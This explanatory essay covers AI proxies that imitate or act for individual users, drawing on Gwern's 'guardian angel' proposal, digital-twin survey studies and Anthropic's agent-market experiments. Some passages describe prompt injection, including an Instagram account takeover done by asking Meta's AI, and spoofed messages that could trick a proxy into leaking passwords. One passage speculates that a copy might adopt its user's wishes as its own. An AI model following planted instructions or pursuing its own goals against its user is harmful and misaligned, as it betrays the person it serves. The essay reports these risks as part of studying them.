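Several writers who tried to make chatbots imitate them blame chat training for the poor results. The blogger lsusr describes one attempt, made when GPT-4o was current, in *I finally got ChatGPT to sound like me*. A plain request produced a post that was "10% me and 90% generic drivel". Having ChatGPT describe what set lsusr apart from similar writers and then exaggerate those traits made the tone fairly convincing, but the result had no jokes, made no larger point and leaned towards conventional opinion. One reader passed on a report that a base model, which is trained to predict the next word but not to chat, had captured the reader's voice at once.

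Gwern likewise thinks that GPT-3 had a better grasp of "Gwern" in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro had in 2026, though the newer model is far more intelligent and was trained on millions more of Gwern's words. These are impressions from people with unusually distinctive styles. Company policy also explains part of the failure. Gwern notes that OpenAI now blocks direct requests to copy an author's style, and such a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

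Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured the effect more directly. In Qwen-72B, detailed personas reduced the distance between simulated people by about 35% in the base model and 59% in the version trained to follow instructions. In Llama 3.2 90B, the reductions were about 29% and 55%. We would expect a reward model shared by all users to have this effect. Models' answers also correlated weakly or negatively with people's on questions of opinion, morality and taste. The correlation was −0.37 for GPT-4o's judgements of how likeable websites were.

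Chat training probably makes models worse at representing differences between people. It is less clear how much this matters for a proxy, because the comparison used attributes instead of individuals, and writing in Nina's voice is a different skill from predicting whether she will go to dinner. The damage may also be partly reversible. Since mid-2025, Gwern has had better results with creative writing by making chat models generate many ideas, analyse them and revise repeatedly, and he now suspects that much of what seemed to be missing was effort.

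A base model may continue Nina's email well, but it hasn't learned to follow instructions or use her calendar reliably. A developer who switched to one would have to train it further, and that training might bring back some of the same uniformity.

### Guardian Angels

Gwern's proposal is the most developed case for user-avatar models. It began partly with a family phone call. Gwern's great-aunt had let her voicemail fill up because she no longer trusted herself to recognise scams, and her daughter screened everything for her. Gwern expected to need similar protection from AI-written scams within a few years. The proposed "guardian angel" would provide that protection and do so much of its user's work that the user became 100 times as productive.

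Gwern argues that assistant chatbots can't act as a proxy for one person. Their makers give them the same personality for every user and treat disagreement between raters as noise. The chatbots make little effort on tasks without a checkable answer. When asked for a poem, they write a safe one, and if the user objects, they change as little as possible. An hour spent correcting them is mostly wasted because their weights stay the same, so users stop trying to teach them.

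The last complaint is that an assistant will obey almost any text. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in what an agent reads so that it follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Gwern gives the example of hackers who got into well-known Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI.

Some of these complaints are now less convincing, including Gwern's dismissal of product memory as simple notes such as "lives in San Francisco". In one of OpenAI's examples from June 2026, ChatGPT plans a trip around a user's interest in wildlife photography, need for strong air conditioning and dislike of cramped seating for people dining alone. Claude applies a corrected fact to every later conversation. But better notes don't give a model new skill or taste, so the complaint about lasting learning still holds for those.

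A guardian angel would start from a model trained for variety and then train on everything available about its user, including emails, chat logs and past sessions. It would keep updating its weights as the user worked. When unsure what the user would want, it would ask, then train on the answer so that it wouldn't have to ask again. It would ask many questions at first and eventually only a few hard ones a day. The user would decide what is worth doing and leave the system to work out how.

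The technical argument relies on two ideas from machine learning. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an agent pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the agent has to learn it from her. DAgger is a method for learning by imitation. The learner acts, an expert says what she would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the answers so far.

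DAgger matters because small errors can accumulate when a model learns only from records such as old emails. Suppose a proxy has a 0.1% chance of error at each of 100 steps. If one error takes it into situations that Nina's records don't cover, and it gets every remaining step wrong, it will make about 0.001 × 100²/2 = 5 errors on average. If her corrections teach it to recover each time, the average is 0.1.

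Gwern says all this "weakly" solves the principal-agent problem. Unlike the estate agent, a guardian angel is supposed to have no interests of its own, because it has learned its user's values. Gwern argues that this would also make prompt injection harder, since a model that "knows who it is" would read an email much as Nina does, without following any instructions in it.

Gwern admits that the proposal doesn't solve AI alignment in general. The first prototype, planned for summer 2026, was to use about a gigabyte of Gwern's own writing, including more than a million chat messages. It would pass an early test if it could turn a one-sentence idea into an essay that Gwern would publish unchanged. Few people have that much writing or such a clear test of success, so a good result would show only that the method works in a favourable case.

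### Whether a copy would serve its original

Imitating Nina and serving her are different goals. An imitator maximises the average of log π(*a* | *s*), where *a* is what Nina did in situation *s*. Xu and colleagues define a personalised agent's goal as maximising expected feedback that reflects the user's satisfaction. The two goals are the same only if Nina always chooses what will satisfy her most, but she regrets some of her refusals.

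Gwern answers that a guardian angel should produce what its user would, "but with higher quality", and help her develop her ideals. But imitating the user doesn't show what counts as higher quality, so someone has to decide whether the better Nina goes out more or learns to enjoy staying at home. This is harder for a person addicted to betting, who could want a proxy to find good odds on Saturday and to block the betting site on Sunday. Gwern's reply to such doubts is that the system should ask the user. That works if she knows what she wants, but her answer may still depend on the day she is asked.

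A model that copies someone's values may not even be their ally. Many of Nina's wishes are about herself, such as getting the promotion or having the last word in an argument with her brother. If a model learns these wishes from her first-person writing, it could in principle treat itself as the "I" and want the promotion for itself. Current models give no strong reason to expect such a rivalry, but calling the copy "allied by definition" assumes that training will attach every wish to the right person. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent can learn that Nina wants coffee and bring her some without wanting coffee itself.

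The learning guarantees are also weaker than they sound. They usually concern regret, which is the difference between the learner's total error and that of the best single model in the class it can choose from:

regret = Σ *L*ₜ(*w*ₜ) − min over *w* of Σ *L*ₜ(*w*)

Here *L*ₜ is the error on the *t*-th example and *w*ₜ the weights at that time. With a good method, the average regret shrinks towards zero. But if the best model in the class would predict only 80% of Nina's choices, a learner with no regret also gets 80%. A stronger guarantee requires the assumption that some setting of the weights can represent her well. This is more plausible for a very large model, but Nina's choices may depend on information the system never receives, such as how she slept. Her answers may also change from one week to the next.

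The security argument is Gwern's speculation, and several readers of the essay doubted it. A model trained to be Nina probably wouldn't send her passwords to a stranger who ordered it to. But it might send them in response to a message that seemed to come from her sister, or a planted note that looked like one of her own reminders. People fall for such tricks, and a close imitation of Nina could inherit that weakness along with her caution.

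Other readers asked whether guardian angels would displace human judgement sooner. Gwern would let the angels take part in politics for their users, and imagines the official copies of members of Congress debating at four in the morning while the members sleep. Gwern replies that users won't have time to check fast AI systems anyway, so a copy that asks them a few difficult questions would preserve more of their judgement than approving everything unread. Defenders also point out that users can choose which work to hand over, as programmers already do with coding agents.

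These replies are reasonable for work that the user still reads. Gwern's target of up to three essays a day leaves about 160 minutes to judge each one, which is plenty. But Gwern also wants the system to ask fewer questions as it does more work. If it asks Nina only three questions a day while making thousands of decisions, her judgement affects most of them only through what the model learned from her earlier. She would also get less practice making these decisions, so she might become worse at teaching the model.

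### An assistant that asks

The other design is a delegate, an assistant that remembers its user and asks when it is unsure. It needs to know when a question is worth Nina's time. If *q* is the probability that its intended action is what she wants, *C* is the cost of a wrong action and *k* is the cost of interrupting her, it should ask when

(1 − *q*) × *C* > *k*

Suppose Nina would spend 30 minutes apologizing for a wrong refusal and half a minute answering a question from the assistant. The assistant should ask unless it is more than 98.3% sure that refusing is right. If the mistake would take up only one minute of her time, it can act without asking whenever it is more than 50% sure. The rule works only if the assistant's probabilities are accurate and it weighs mistakes and interruptions roughly as she would.

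This design is easier to inspect and correct. Nina can delete a note that wrongly lists Thai food among her dislikes, but in a fine-tuned model the same error would be spread across the weights, with no single entry to delete. A developer can also test one set of weights before releasing it to everyone. Personal training makes a slightly different model for each user, and GPT-6 Astra's perfect result on OpenAI's test of exceeding limits might not hold for all of them. Gwern notes that even fine-tuning on purely helpful answers can sometimes make a model misbehave in unrelated ways.

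The assistant's notes may miss habits that Nina has never put into words, and if it asks her too many questions, she will learn to approve without reading. The company that makes it also has its own interests, but a guardian angel would need a company too. Gwern proposes a start-up with tamper-proof servers and a legal duty to the public, and those protections would be just as useful for an assistant.

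The assistant is currently the better choice for sending messages and spending money, because it can act on a clear instruction without predicting the user well. A user-avatar model is more useful for writing, where Nina can read a draft and immediately tell whether it sounds like her. One system could use both. The user-avatar model would predict what Nina would say, without access to her accounts, and the assistant would treat that prediction as evidence when deciding whether to act or ask her.

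## Testing whether a model can predict a particular person

An assistant that consults a user-avatar model needs an estimate of how often that model is right about its user. Researchers usually call such a model a "digital twin" and test it by comparing its answers to survey questions with the person's own answers. Answering a survey question is very different from deciding whether to accept a dinner invitation, but many people can answer the same question, so researchers can separate how well the twin predicts one person from how well it predicts people in general.

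### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built a twin of each of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person 99 scripted questions, on subjects from childhood to monthly bills, and about 80 follow-up questions of its own. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' opinions and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Their retest agreement on the GSS, the share of questions they answered the same way both times, was 79.5%.

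In the November 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts each person's GSS answers from different kinds of information about them. The researchers removed the questions it was predicting from its input. They also dropped 27 GSS questions that closely resembled interview questions, which left 150 to score. The fine-tuned model in the table is Qwen3.5-27B, an open model the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions.

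| Information about the person | Accuracy | Divided by retest agreement | Progress from the most common answer to retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
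| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by retest agreement seems fair, since people don't always repeat their own answers. In the first version of the study, in 2024, GPT-4o scored 85% by this method using interviews. Claude Opus 5.5 now reaches 92% with interviews and surveys together, and the fine-tuned model reaches 95%. But a model given only someone's age, gender, race, party and ideology gets 76%, and predicting the most common answer for everyone gets 75%, so only 17 points of the 92% come from telling people apart. The final column of the table therefore counts the most common answer as zero and retest agreement as 100%. On that scale, demographics add almost nothing, and interviews and surveys together score about two-thirds.

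Two-thirds is still a good result, because no method that gives everyone the same answer can score above 59.3%. The twins must therefore be distinguishing between people. On questions with ordered answers, the estimated correlation across people between the twin's answer and the person's was 0.64, compared with 0.76 between the person's own two answers. These are latent correlations, which estimate the link between underlying attitudes and are usually higher than correlations between the raw answers.

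For 200 participants, the twins also gave a probability for each possible answer. These probabilities were well calibrated: answers rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time. An assistant needs calibrated probabilities to decide when to ask its user a question. Demographic twins were also well calibrated, but their forecasts were only slightly better than always forecasting the whole sample's distribution of answers. The Brier skill score, which measures the fraction by which a forecaster reduces the Brier score of that baseline, was 0.03 for demographics and 0.28 for interviews and surveys together.

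The twins did much worse in the games, such as one in which the player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. Within each game, the correlation between the combined twins' choices and their people's averaged only 0.11, compared with 0.44 between the people's own choices two weeks apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.29, compared with 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.28 for a rule that predicted the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. A proxy that spends its user's money would have the same problem.

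Part of the two-hour interview is enough to get most of the benefit. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so the twins relied mainly on what people said and much less on how they said it. Twins based on the paragraph people wrote about themselves were no more accurate than twins based on demographics.

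A better chat model also didn't make the personal information more useful. Claude Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o for both the demographic twins and the detailed ones. With either model, interviews and surveys added about 12 points over demographics alone. Opus 5.5 was probably better at predicting how Americans in general answer the GSS. The comparison covers only two models, and the researchers gave GPT-4o more elaborate instructions, but the result is what we would expect if general capability and likeness to a particular person are separate.

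Three of the authors later co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. They designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before founding the company, but the revision came afterward.

### The Columbia mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got far weaker results from the 19 studies in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited back the people in the Twin-2K-500 survey dataset, and 1,784 took part. The new studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to the original survey, which covered subjects including personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and had it answer the new questions as that person's digital twin.

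Across people, the full twins' answers correlated with the real ones at 0.20 on average, about as strong as the link between height and intelligence. The demographic twins' answers correlated at 0.15. Accuracy, measured as 100% minus the average error as a share of the scale, was 74.8% for the full twins, 74.6% for the demographic twins, 73.4% for a model with no information about the person, and 62.9% for random answers.

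Peng and colleagues give an example of how the correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Demographic twins predict 3 for both, while full twins predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are wrong by one point, but the full twins put the two people in the right order. The right order is enough for a company that wants to know which customers are most likely to buy something, but Nina's proxy has to predict her actual answer.

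GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's best correlation was 0.23, with random variation in its answers switched off.

The mega-study also describes five ways twins distort the people they imitate. Park and colleagues tested their own twins for the same distortions.

| Distortion | In the mega-study | In Park and colleagues' twins with interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|
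| Too little individuality | Twins are closer to the model's default answers than to their people | Reversed: 73% agreement with the person, 64% with the default |
| Stereotyping | Twins are closer to demographic twins than to their people | Slightly reversed: 73% agreement with the person, 69% with the demographic twin |
| Unequal accuracy | Twins are better for people who are richer, better educated or politically moderate | The gap by education is 2.7 points, down from 6.9 with demographics alone |
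| Ideological bias | Twins are more favourable to both people and technology | Almost no lean to the left or right, but somewhat more trust in people |
| Too much rationality | Twins know facts their people don't, and choose the textbook answer | No improvement across the five games |

Park and colleagues' twins probably did better because their information was closer to the questions. For example, the GSS asks about many kinds of public spending, and a person's answer on health is good evidence of their answer on education. The interview covered work, family, religion and politics, as the GSS does. It contained the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. In the mega-study, a model had to use personality test results to predict an opinion about hiring by algorithm.

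Predicting answers to the GSS itself isn't easy for models. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models' simulated GSS answers with predictions from a lookup table based on demographics. It tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with two ways of answering. None of the eight combinations beat the lookup table's accuracy of about 59%.

### Separating a person from the average

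Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can score well with very little information about its person. They split each answer into an item mean, a stable personal difference and noise. The item mean is the average human answer to that question. The stable personal difference is the part of a person's departure from the item mean that would recur if she answered again later, and noise is the part that wouldn't. The invented table below splits three of Nina's answers, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

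| Question | Item mean | Stable personal difference | Noise | Nina's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much do you enjoy dinners on weeknights? | 70 | −25 | +5 | 50 |
| How willing are you to give up your seat on a train? | 80 | +5 | −5 | 80 |
| How willing are you to pay more for a quiet hotel room? | 40 | +35 | −5 | 70 |

Nina's stable differences average +5, so she tends to give slightly higher answers than other people. Subtracting 5 from each leaves question-specific differences of −30, 0 and +30. A model with no information about Nina could answer 70, 80 and 40. Its errors would be 20, 0 and 30, an average of about 17, so it would be 83% accurate but would still send her to too many dinners and book her a room above the bar.

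To measure individual fidelity, Ahn and colleagues subtract the human item mean from both the people's answers and the model's predictions, and then square the correlation between the two sets of differences:

*R*² = Corr²(*z* − *z̄*, *ẑ* − *z̄*)

Here *z* is a person's answer, *ẑ* is the model's prediction and *z̄* is the item mean. The result is the share of the variance between people that the predictions can explain. Predicting the item mean for everyone explains none of it.

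They applied this to predictions for four public datasets. The models explained 4.4% of the variance in the mega-study, 5.3% in Twin-2K-500, and 1.8% in SocSci210, a collection of 210 social-science experiments. The highest figure was 10.8%, for four political questions from a survey on the 2016 US election, where the predictions came from the much older GPT-3. In all four datasets, predicting each item's mean for everyone was more accurate than using the model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points.

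These figures are more damning because people's differences are not mostly noise. People in Twin-2K-500 answered 49 of the questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variance in their differences was stable. Question-specific differences made up 54.8 points of this, and general tendency made up 6.4. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of that part.

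The results behind the average also varied widely by topic. On ten questions about people's own support for various policies, the model recovered roughly a quarter of the question-specific part. On 29 questions outside that set of policy tasks, it recovered less than 1%, although people's answers to these were nearly as stable.

The records contained some of the missing information. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical method that predicts an answer from a weighted sum of the person's earlier answers. It explained 15.4% of the variance in Twin-2K-500, about three times as much as GPT-4.1-mini did. The regression had the advantage of learning its weights from other people's answers to the question it was predicting, but the language model still clearly failed to use much of what it had read.

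These results help with the forecasting question about individual fidelity in 2028, whose threshold is half of what people's own consistency allows. On these 49 questions, people's differences correlated at 0.61 between the two occasions, so half is about 0.31. An *R*² of 5.3% is a correlation of 0.23, and the regression's 15.4% is a correlation of 0.39. The threshold is much closer than "a tenth" suggests. A model could also exceed the retest correlation, because both of the person's answers contain noise. A model that predicted the stable part of the answers perfectly would correlate with a single answer at √0.612 = 0.78. Half of that is 0.39, which the regression just reaches.

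The newest model Ahn and colleagues scored was Gemini 3 Pro, so models from 2026 might do better on these datasets. But Gemini 3 Pro did worse than GPT-4.1 in the mega-study, and Park and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 gives little reason to expect a stronger model alone to close the gap.

### Whether fine-tuning helps

Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Park and colleagues' open model from 69.0% to 75.2%. But Ahn and colleagues found that two models recovered less of the question-specific differences after fine-tuning than before. The two groups trained their models on different data, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

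| Fine-tuned model | What it trained on | What it had to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, Park and colleagues | Other people's answers to the test questions | New people, same questions | Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2% |
| GPT-4.1, mega-study | Participants' answers to the earlier survey | New questions | Question-specific variance recovered fell from 4.3 points to 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Twin-2K-500 | 500 people's records | Survey questions that people answered twice | Question-specific variance recovered fell from 5.7 points to 0.5 |
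| Qwen2.5-14B, SocSci210 | 170 experiments | 40 other experiments | *R*² was 7.6% on the training experiments and 0.7% on the others |

The SocSci210 result is the clearest. GPT-4o-mini, without fine-tuning, had an *R*² of 1.5% on the training experiments and 1.8% on the others. Fine-tuning therefore helped a lot with questions from the training experiments but not at all with new ones. Park and colleagues tested their model on new people, but with questions that were in its training data. That data included answers to each question from about 840 other participants, so the model could learn, for example, which kinds of churchgoers support prayer in schools.

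We can't tell from accuracy alone how much of the fine-tuned twins' gain is individual fidelity. If fine-tuning lowered every prediction by one point, the twins that predicted 3 and 5 for people who had answered 2 and 4 would both become exactly right, but the model would be no better at telling the two people apart. Some of the gain may come from this kind of shift, since the fine-tuned twins' item means were on average 0.11 standard deviations from the real ones, compared with 0.16 for the Claude twins.

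But better item means can't explain the whole result. The researchers trained a second copy of the model in the same way but gave it only demographics. It had the same opportunity to learn the typical answers, yet reached only 62.2%. The other 13 points depend on the information about each person in the interviews and surveys. The fine-tuned model therefore has real individual fidelity on the GSS, but how much of that came from the fine-tuning is less certain. Comparing the model's correlation across people on each question before and after training would settle that.

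In the games, the fine-tuned model had a smaller average error than Claude (0.24 compared with 0.29), but only because it gave nearly everyone the same answer to each item, and that answer was closer to the item's mean.

Fine-tuning can also make a group of twins look more human without making any twin more like the person it models. In the mega-study, fine-tuning raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the question-specific variance they recovered fell by more than half. The twins with unusual opinions were not the ones modeled on people who held those opinions.

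How researchers ask the questions may matter as much as training. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tested how well a model could predict each person's ability to tell true information from false. The correlation with people's real scores was 0.12 for an untuned model and 0.17 after fine-tuning with LoRA. Asking an untuned model about one item at a time raised the correlation to 0.31. The best result, 0.37, came from combining LoRA with a small extra neural network.

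The case that Park and colleagues tested is realistic for common decisions when a company has millions of users. Many people choose between a cheap flight and a refundable one, and a model could learn from their choices how someone like Nina tends to decide. Other users' choices would help much less when her brother asks to borrow her car for a month. The 2028 forecasting question is also about the easier case, because a developer could train on the published answers to its questions.

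For guardian angels, Gwern proposes training a separate model for each person, which none of these teams did. The mega-study team came closest when they trained GPT-4.1 on earlier answers from people in the same group, and the model then did badly on new questions. This result is discouraging, but it doesn't rule out Gwern's proposal, which would use years of messages and corrections rather than survey answers.

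### Writing style and sequences of behaviour

Multiple-choice surveys don't test how a person writes. *TwinVoice*, a benchmark from 2025, tests how well models imitate a person in public posts, private conversations and speech in a role. It scores six abilities separately, including consistency of opinions, memory, word choice, tone and sentence structure. Models at the time did moderately well overall but considerably worse than people, and were particularly weak on sentence structure and memory.

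The separate scores are useful because good style can hide a bad prediction. Nina's friend would probably notice a message with the wrong tone, but he couldn't tell from the right tone whether she would have accepted his invitation. A style test also needs its own version of the item mean. If the alternatives to Nina's real message come from strangers of different ages and backgrounds, a model may pick hers just by recognising how people her age write. Messages from her sister or her closest colleague would be a harder and fairer comparison.

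*BehaviorChain*, another benchmark from 2025, tests models on sequences of behaviour. It contains 15,846 behaviours by 1,001 personas, and a model has to predict what each persona does next as the situation develops. Even the best models of the time struggled. Errors accumulate over a long sequence, which a survey with separate questions doesn't reveal but which would soon affect a proxy planning a holiday.

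### How to test a user-avatar model

Suppose a company offers Nina a user-avatar model and claims that it is "94% as consistent as you are". An independent tester can check this claim by writing 100 yes-or-no questions about choices the model might have to make for her. Neither the questions nor her answers should appear in the model's data. If her emails already say that she refused an invitation, asking the model to predict the refusal only tests whether it can search her emails.

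The questions should be newly written as well as new to the model. The mega-study's twins behaved as published research would predict in a famous experiment on the default effect, which is people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The model's training data probably included descriptions of that experiment. In a new experiment on the same effect, the twins didn't show it.

The tester then asks a few hundred other people the same questions to find the most common answer to each, which replaces the item mean for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the most common answers match Nina's on 70 of 100 questions and the model's predictions match hers on 80. If the model's prediction and the most common answer differ on 30 questions, the model must be right on 20 of them and the most common answer on 10. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur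 about one time in ten, so 100 questions are barely enough to show that the model's predictions reflect anything specific to Nina.

Some weeks later, Nina answers the questions again without seeing her earlier answers. If she gives the same answer to 85 of them, the model's score of 80 is 94% of her retest agreement, so the company's claim was true. But always predicting the most common answer scores 70, which is 82% on the same measure. The model's improvement over that baseline is 10 of a possible 15 points, or two-thirds. The retest also shows which questions Nina answers inconsistently. On those, a confident prediction from the model is a bad sign, and a proxy would do better to ask her.

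Results should be reported separately for each topic. Park and colleagues' results show how much topics can differ in agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Kind of question | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | The person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and voting | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
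| Health, happiness and other self-descriptions | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Facts and behaviour | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Personality | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Accuracy also depends on the source of the information. Interviews alone did better than surveys alone on facts and self-descriptions, while surveys did better on attitudes. Results for a topic in one study may not carry over to another. Ahn and colleagues' models did best on people's support for policies, but the mega-study's twins did worse on politics than on most other subjects.

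Reporting accuracy by topic requires many more questions. With 20 questions on a topic and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy could easily be from 50% to 90%. Nina is unlikely to answer several hundred questions twice, so a company would have to combine results from many users to find out which topics its models handle well. It could then use a shorter test to check whether Nina is an exception. If money is one of the topics, the test should include some choices with real money, because Park and colleagues' twins predicted people's opinions far better than their choices in the games.

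## Testing whether an agent acts well for a person

A survey can show whether a model knows what Nina would choose, but an agent also has to get it for her. Suppose she asks her agent to sell an old bicycle. A tester can compare the price it gets with what another agent, or Nina herself, would have got. The sale also has to match what she wanted. If she hoped the bicycle would go to a student in her building, selling it to a dealer for $10 more would go against her wishes despite the better price.

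Nina may not be able to tell how well the agent did. She sees one buyer and one price, and never learns what a better agent would have found. Economists call something a credence good if customers can't judge its quality even after paying for it, as with some car repairs. The easiest way to evaluate an agent is to ask its users whether they are happy, but their answers are useful only if people are happier when the agent has done better.

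### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with goods that people actually wanted to sell. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

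The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging system. Nobody could step in or approve a deal, so the agents acted within set limits. Anthropic doesn't think people should use agents this way outside an experiment.

Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, but participants didn't learn which until after a survey. Its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to hand over the goods.

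The mixed markets show how much the choice of model mattered. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
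| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average participant made between five and six purchases or sales per market, so two more is a large difference. The price differences are also large relative to the median price of $12. Expensive items probably account for much of the average gain, though, so the mean price of $20.05 is a better comparison. Relative to the mean price, Opus earned sellers about 13% more and saved buyers about 12%. One seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

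The price estimates compare each item with itself, which removes differences in quality. They may still be somewhat too high, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better ones. A gain in price for one side is a loss for the other, so if everyone switched to the stronger model, these gains would mostly cancel out, and people as a group would benefit only from the additional deals.

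Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference to the price. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could have been due to chance. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining didn't pay less.

### Whether people noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06, both almost exactly in the middle. These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem that participants missed a difference between the deals, because a broken bicycle has no single correct price. A buyer and seller could reasonably call both $38 and $65 fair.

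The survey also showed people what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher. If all 28 had decided by tossing a coin, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be

2 × [C(28, 17) + C(28, 18) + … + C(28, 28)] / 2²⁸ = 0.345

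so the result is compatible with chance. A split of 20 to 8 would have been needed to bring the probability below the usual threshold of 5%.

In this sample, 61% of people preferred the Opus result. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 76%, so the data are compatible with no preference and also with a fairly strong preference for Opus. If the true share were 61%, a study would need about 170 comparable participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. The experiment shows that the stronger model got better deals, but it leaves open whether people can tell the difference.

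People who preferred the Haiku result were not necessarily mistaken. Someone may be happier with a book she has wanted for years than with a better price for her old lamp. The ranking reflects both how well the deals matched people's wishes and whether people noticed the quality of the bargaining, and it can't separate the two.

The sample was also unusual because the participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, and they were trading with colleagues. One asked his agent to be nice for that reason. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Afterwards, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service, but other people might be much less keen. People did not bargain for themselves in any of the markets, so nobody knows whether the agents did better than their owners would have.

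One mistake shows why a good result isn't enough. When participants came to exchange their goods, one found that his agent had bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had matched his taste perfectly, but a ten-minute interview hadn't revealed what he already had.

### Project Swap

Anthropic's next experiment, *Project Swap*, published in September 2026, directly measured how well agents matched their owners. Employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away. Each person chatted for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and their agent then went to a trading floor to find them a better book.

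The participants also ranked ten books by how much they interested them, and their agents tried to predict the ranking. The agents put 61% of the 45 possible pairs of books in the right order, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is still much closer to guessing than to a perfect match. A ranking by general popularity would probably get more than half of the pairs right too.

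Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. When Anthropic reran the trading floors dozens of times with other models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, as in Project Deal.

### Advisers and delegates

The agents in both markets acted without approval. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do better when they keep control. In the study, 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three. They held chips of different colours, and the value of each colour was private and differed from player to player. On every turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the others accepted or declined.

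Each person played three games in random order, with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash in each. Players could always ignore the help and make their own moves. The researchers measured what share of the largest possible gain each group achieved. They compared this with the 53.7% achieved by groups in an earlier experiment without AI.

| Kind of help | What the model does | Change in the group's share of the possible gain | Players who would choose it again |
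|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Recommends a move, which the player can change | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach | Comments on the player's own planned move | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate | Makes the move, and the player can't veto it | +8.4 points | 19% |
| None | | | 21% |

People preferred the adviser, although groups did best with the delegate. That preference may still have been reasonable. By design, the instructions left out the fact that the model was better at the game than people, and one player who chose the adviser liked having "full control".

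The delegate's advantage is also less certain than it appears in the table. The gain of 8.4 points has a *p* of 0.033 on its own, but the researchers compared three kinds of help with the baseline, which raises the odds of a lucky result. After correction for this, *p* is 0.10. The individual gain of 2.8 points was not significant either. The 8.4-point estimate also looks a little high, because it puts the groups at about 62%, while simulated groups made up entirely of agents reached 59.5%. More than a third of the players with access to the delegate never let it make a proposal.

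Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter", meaning that players with an adviser changed or ignored its proposals and went back to cautious, even swaps. Some of the evidence supports this. In the adviser games, accepted trades that began with the model's help produced a joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades players thought of themselves.

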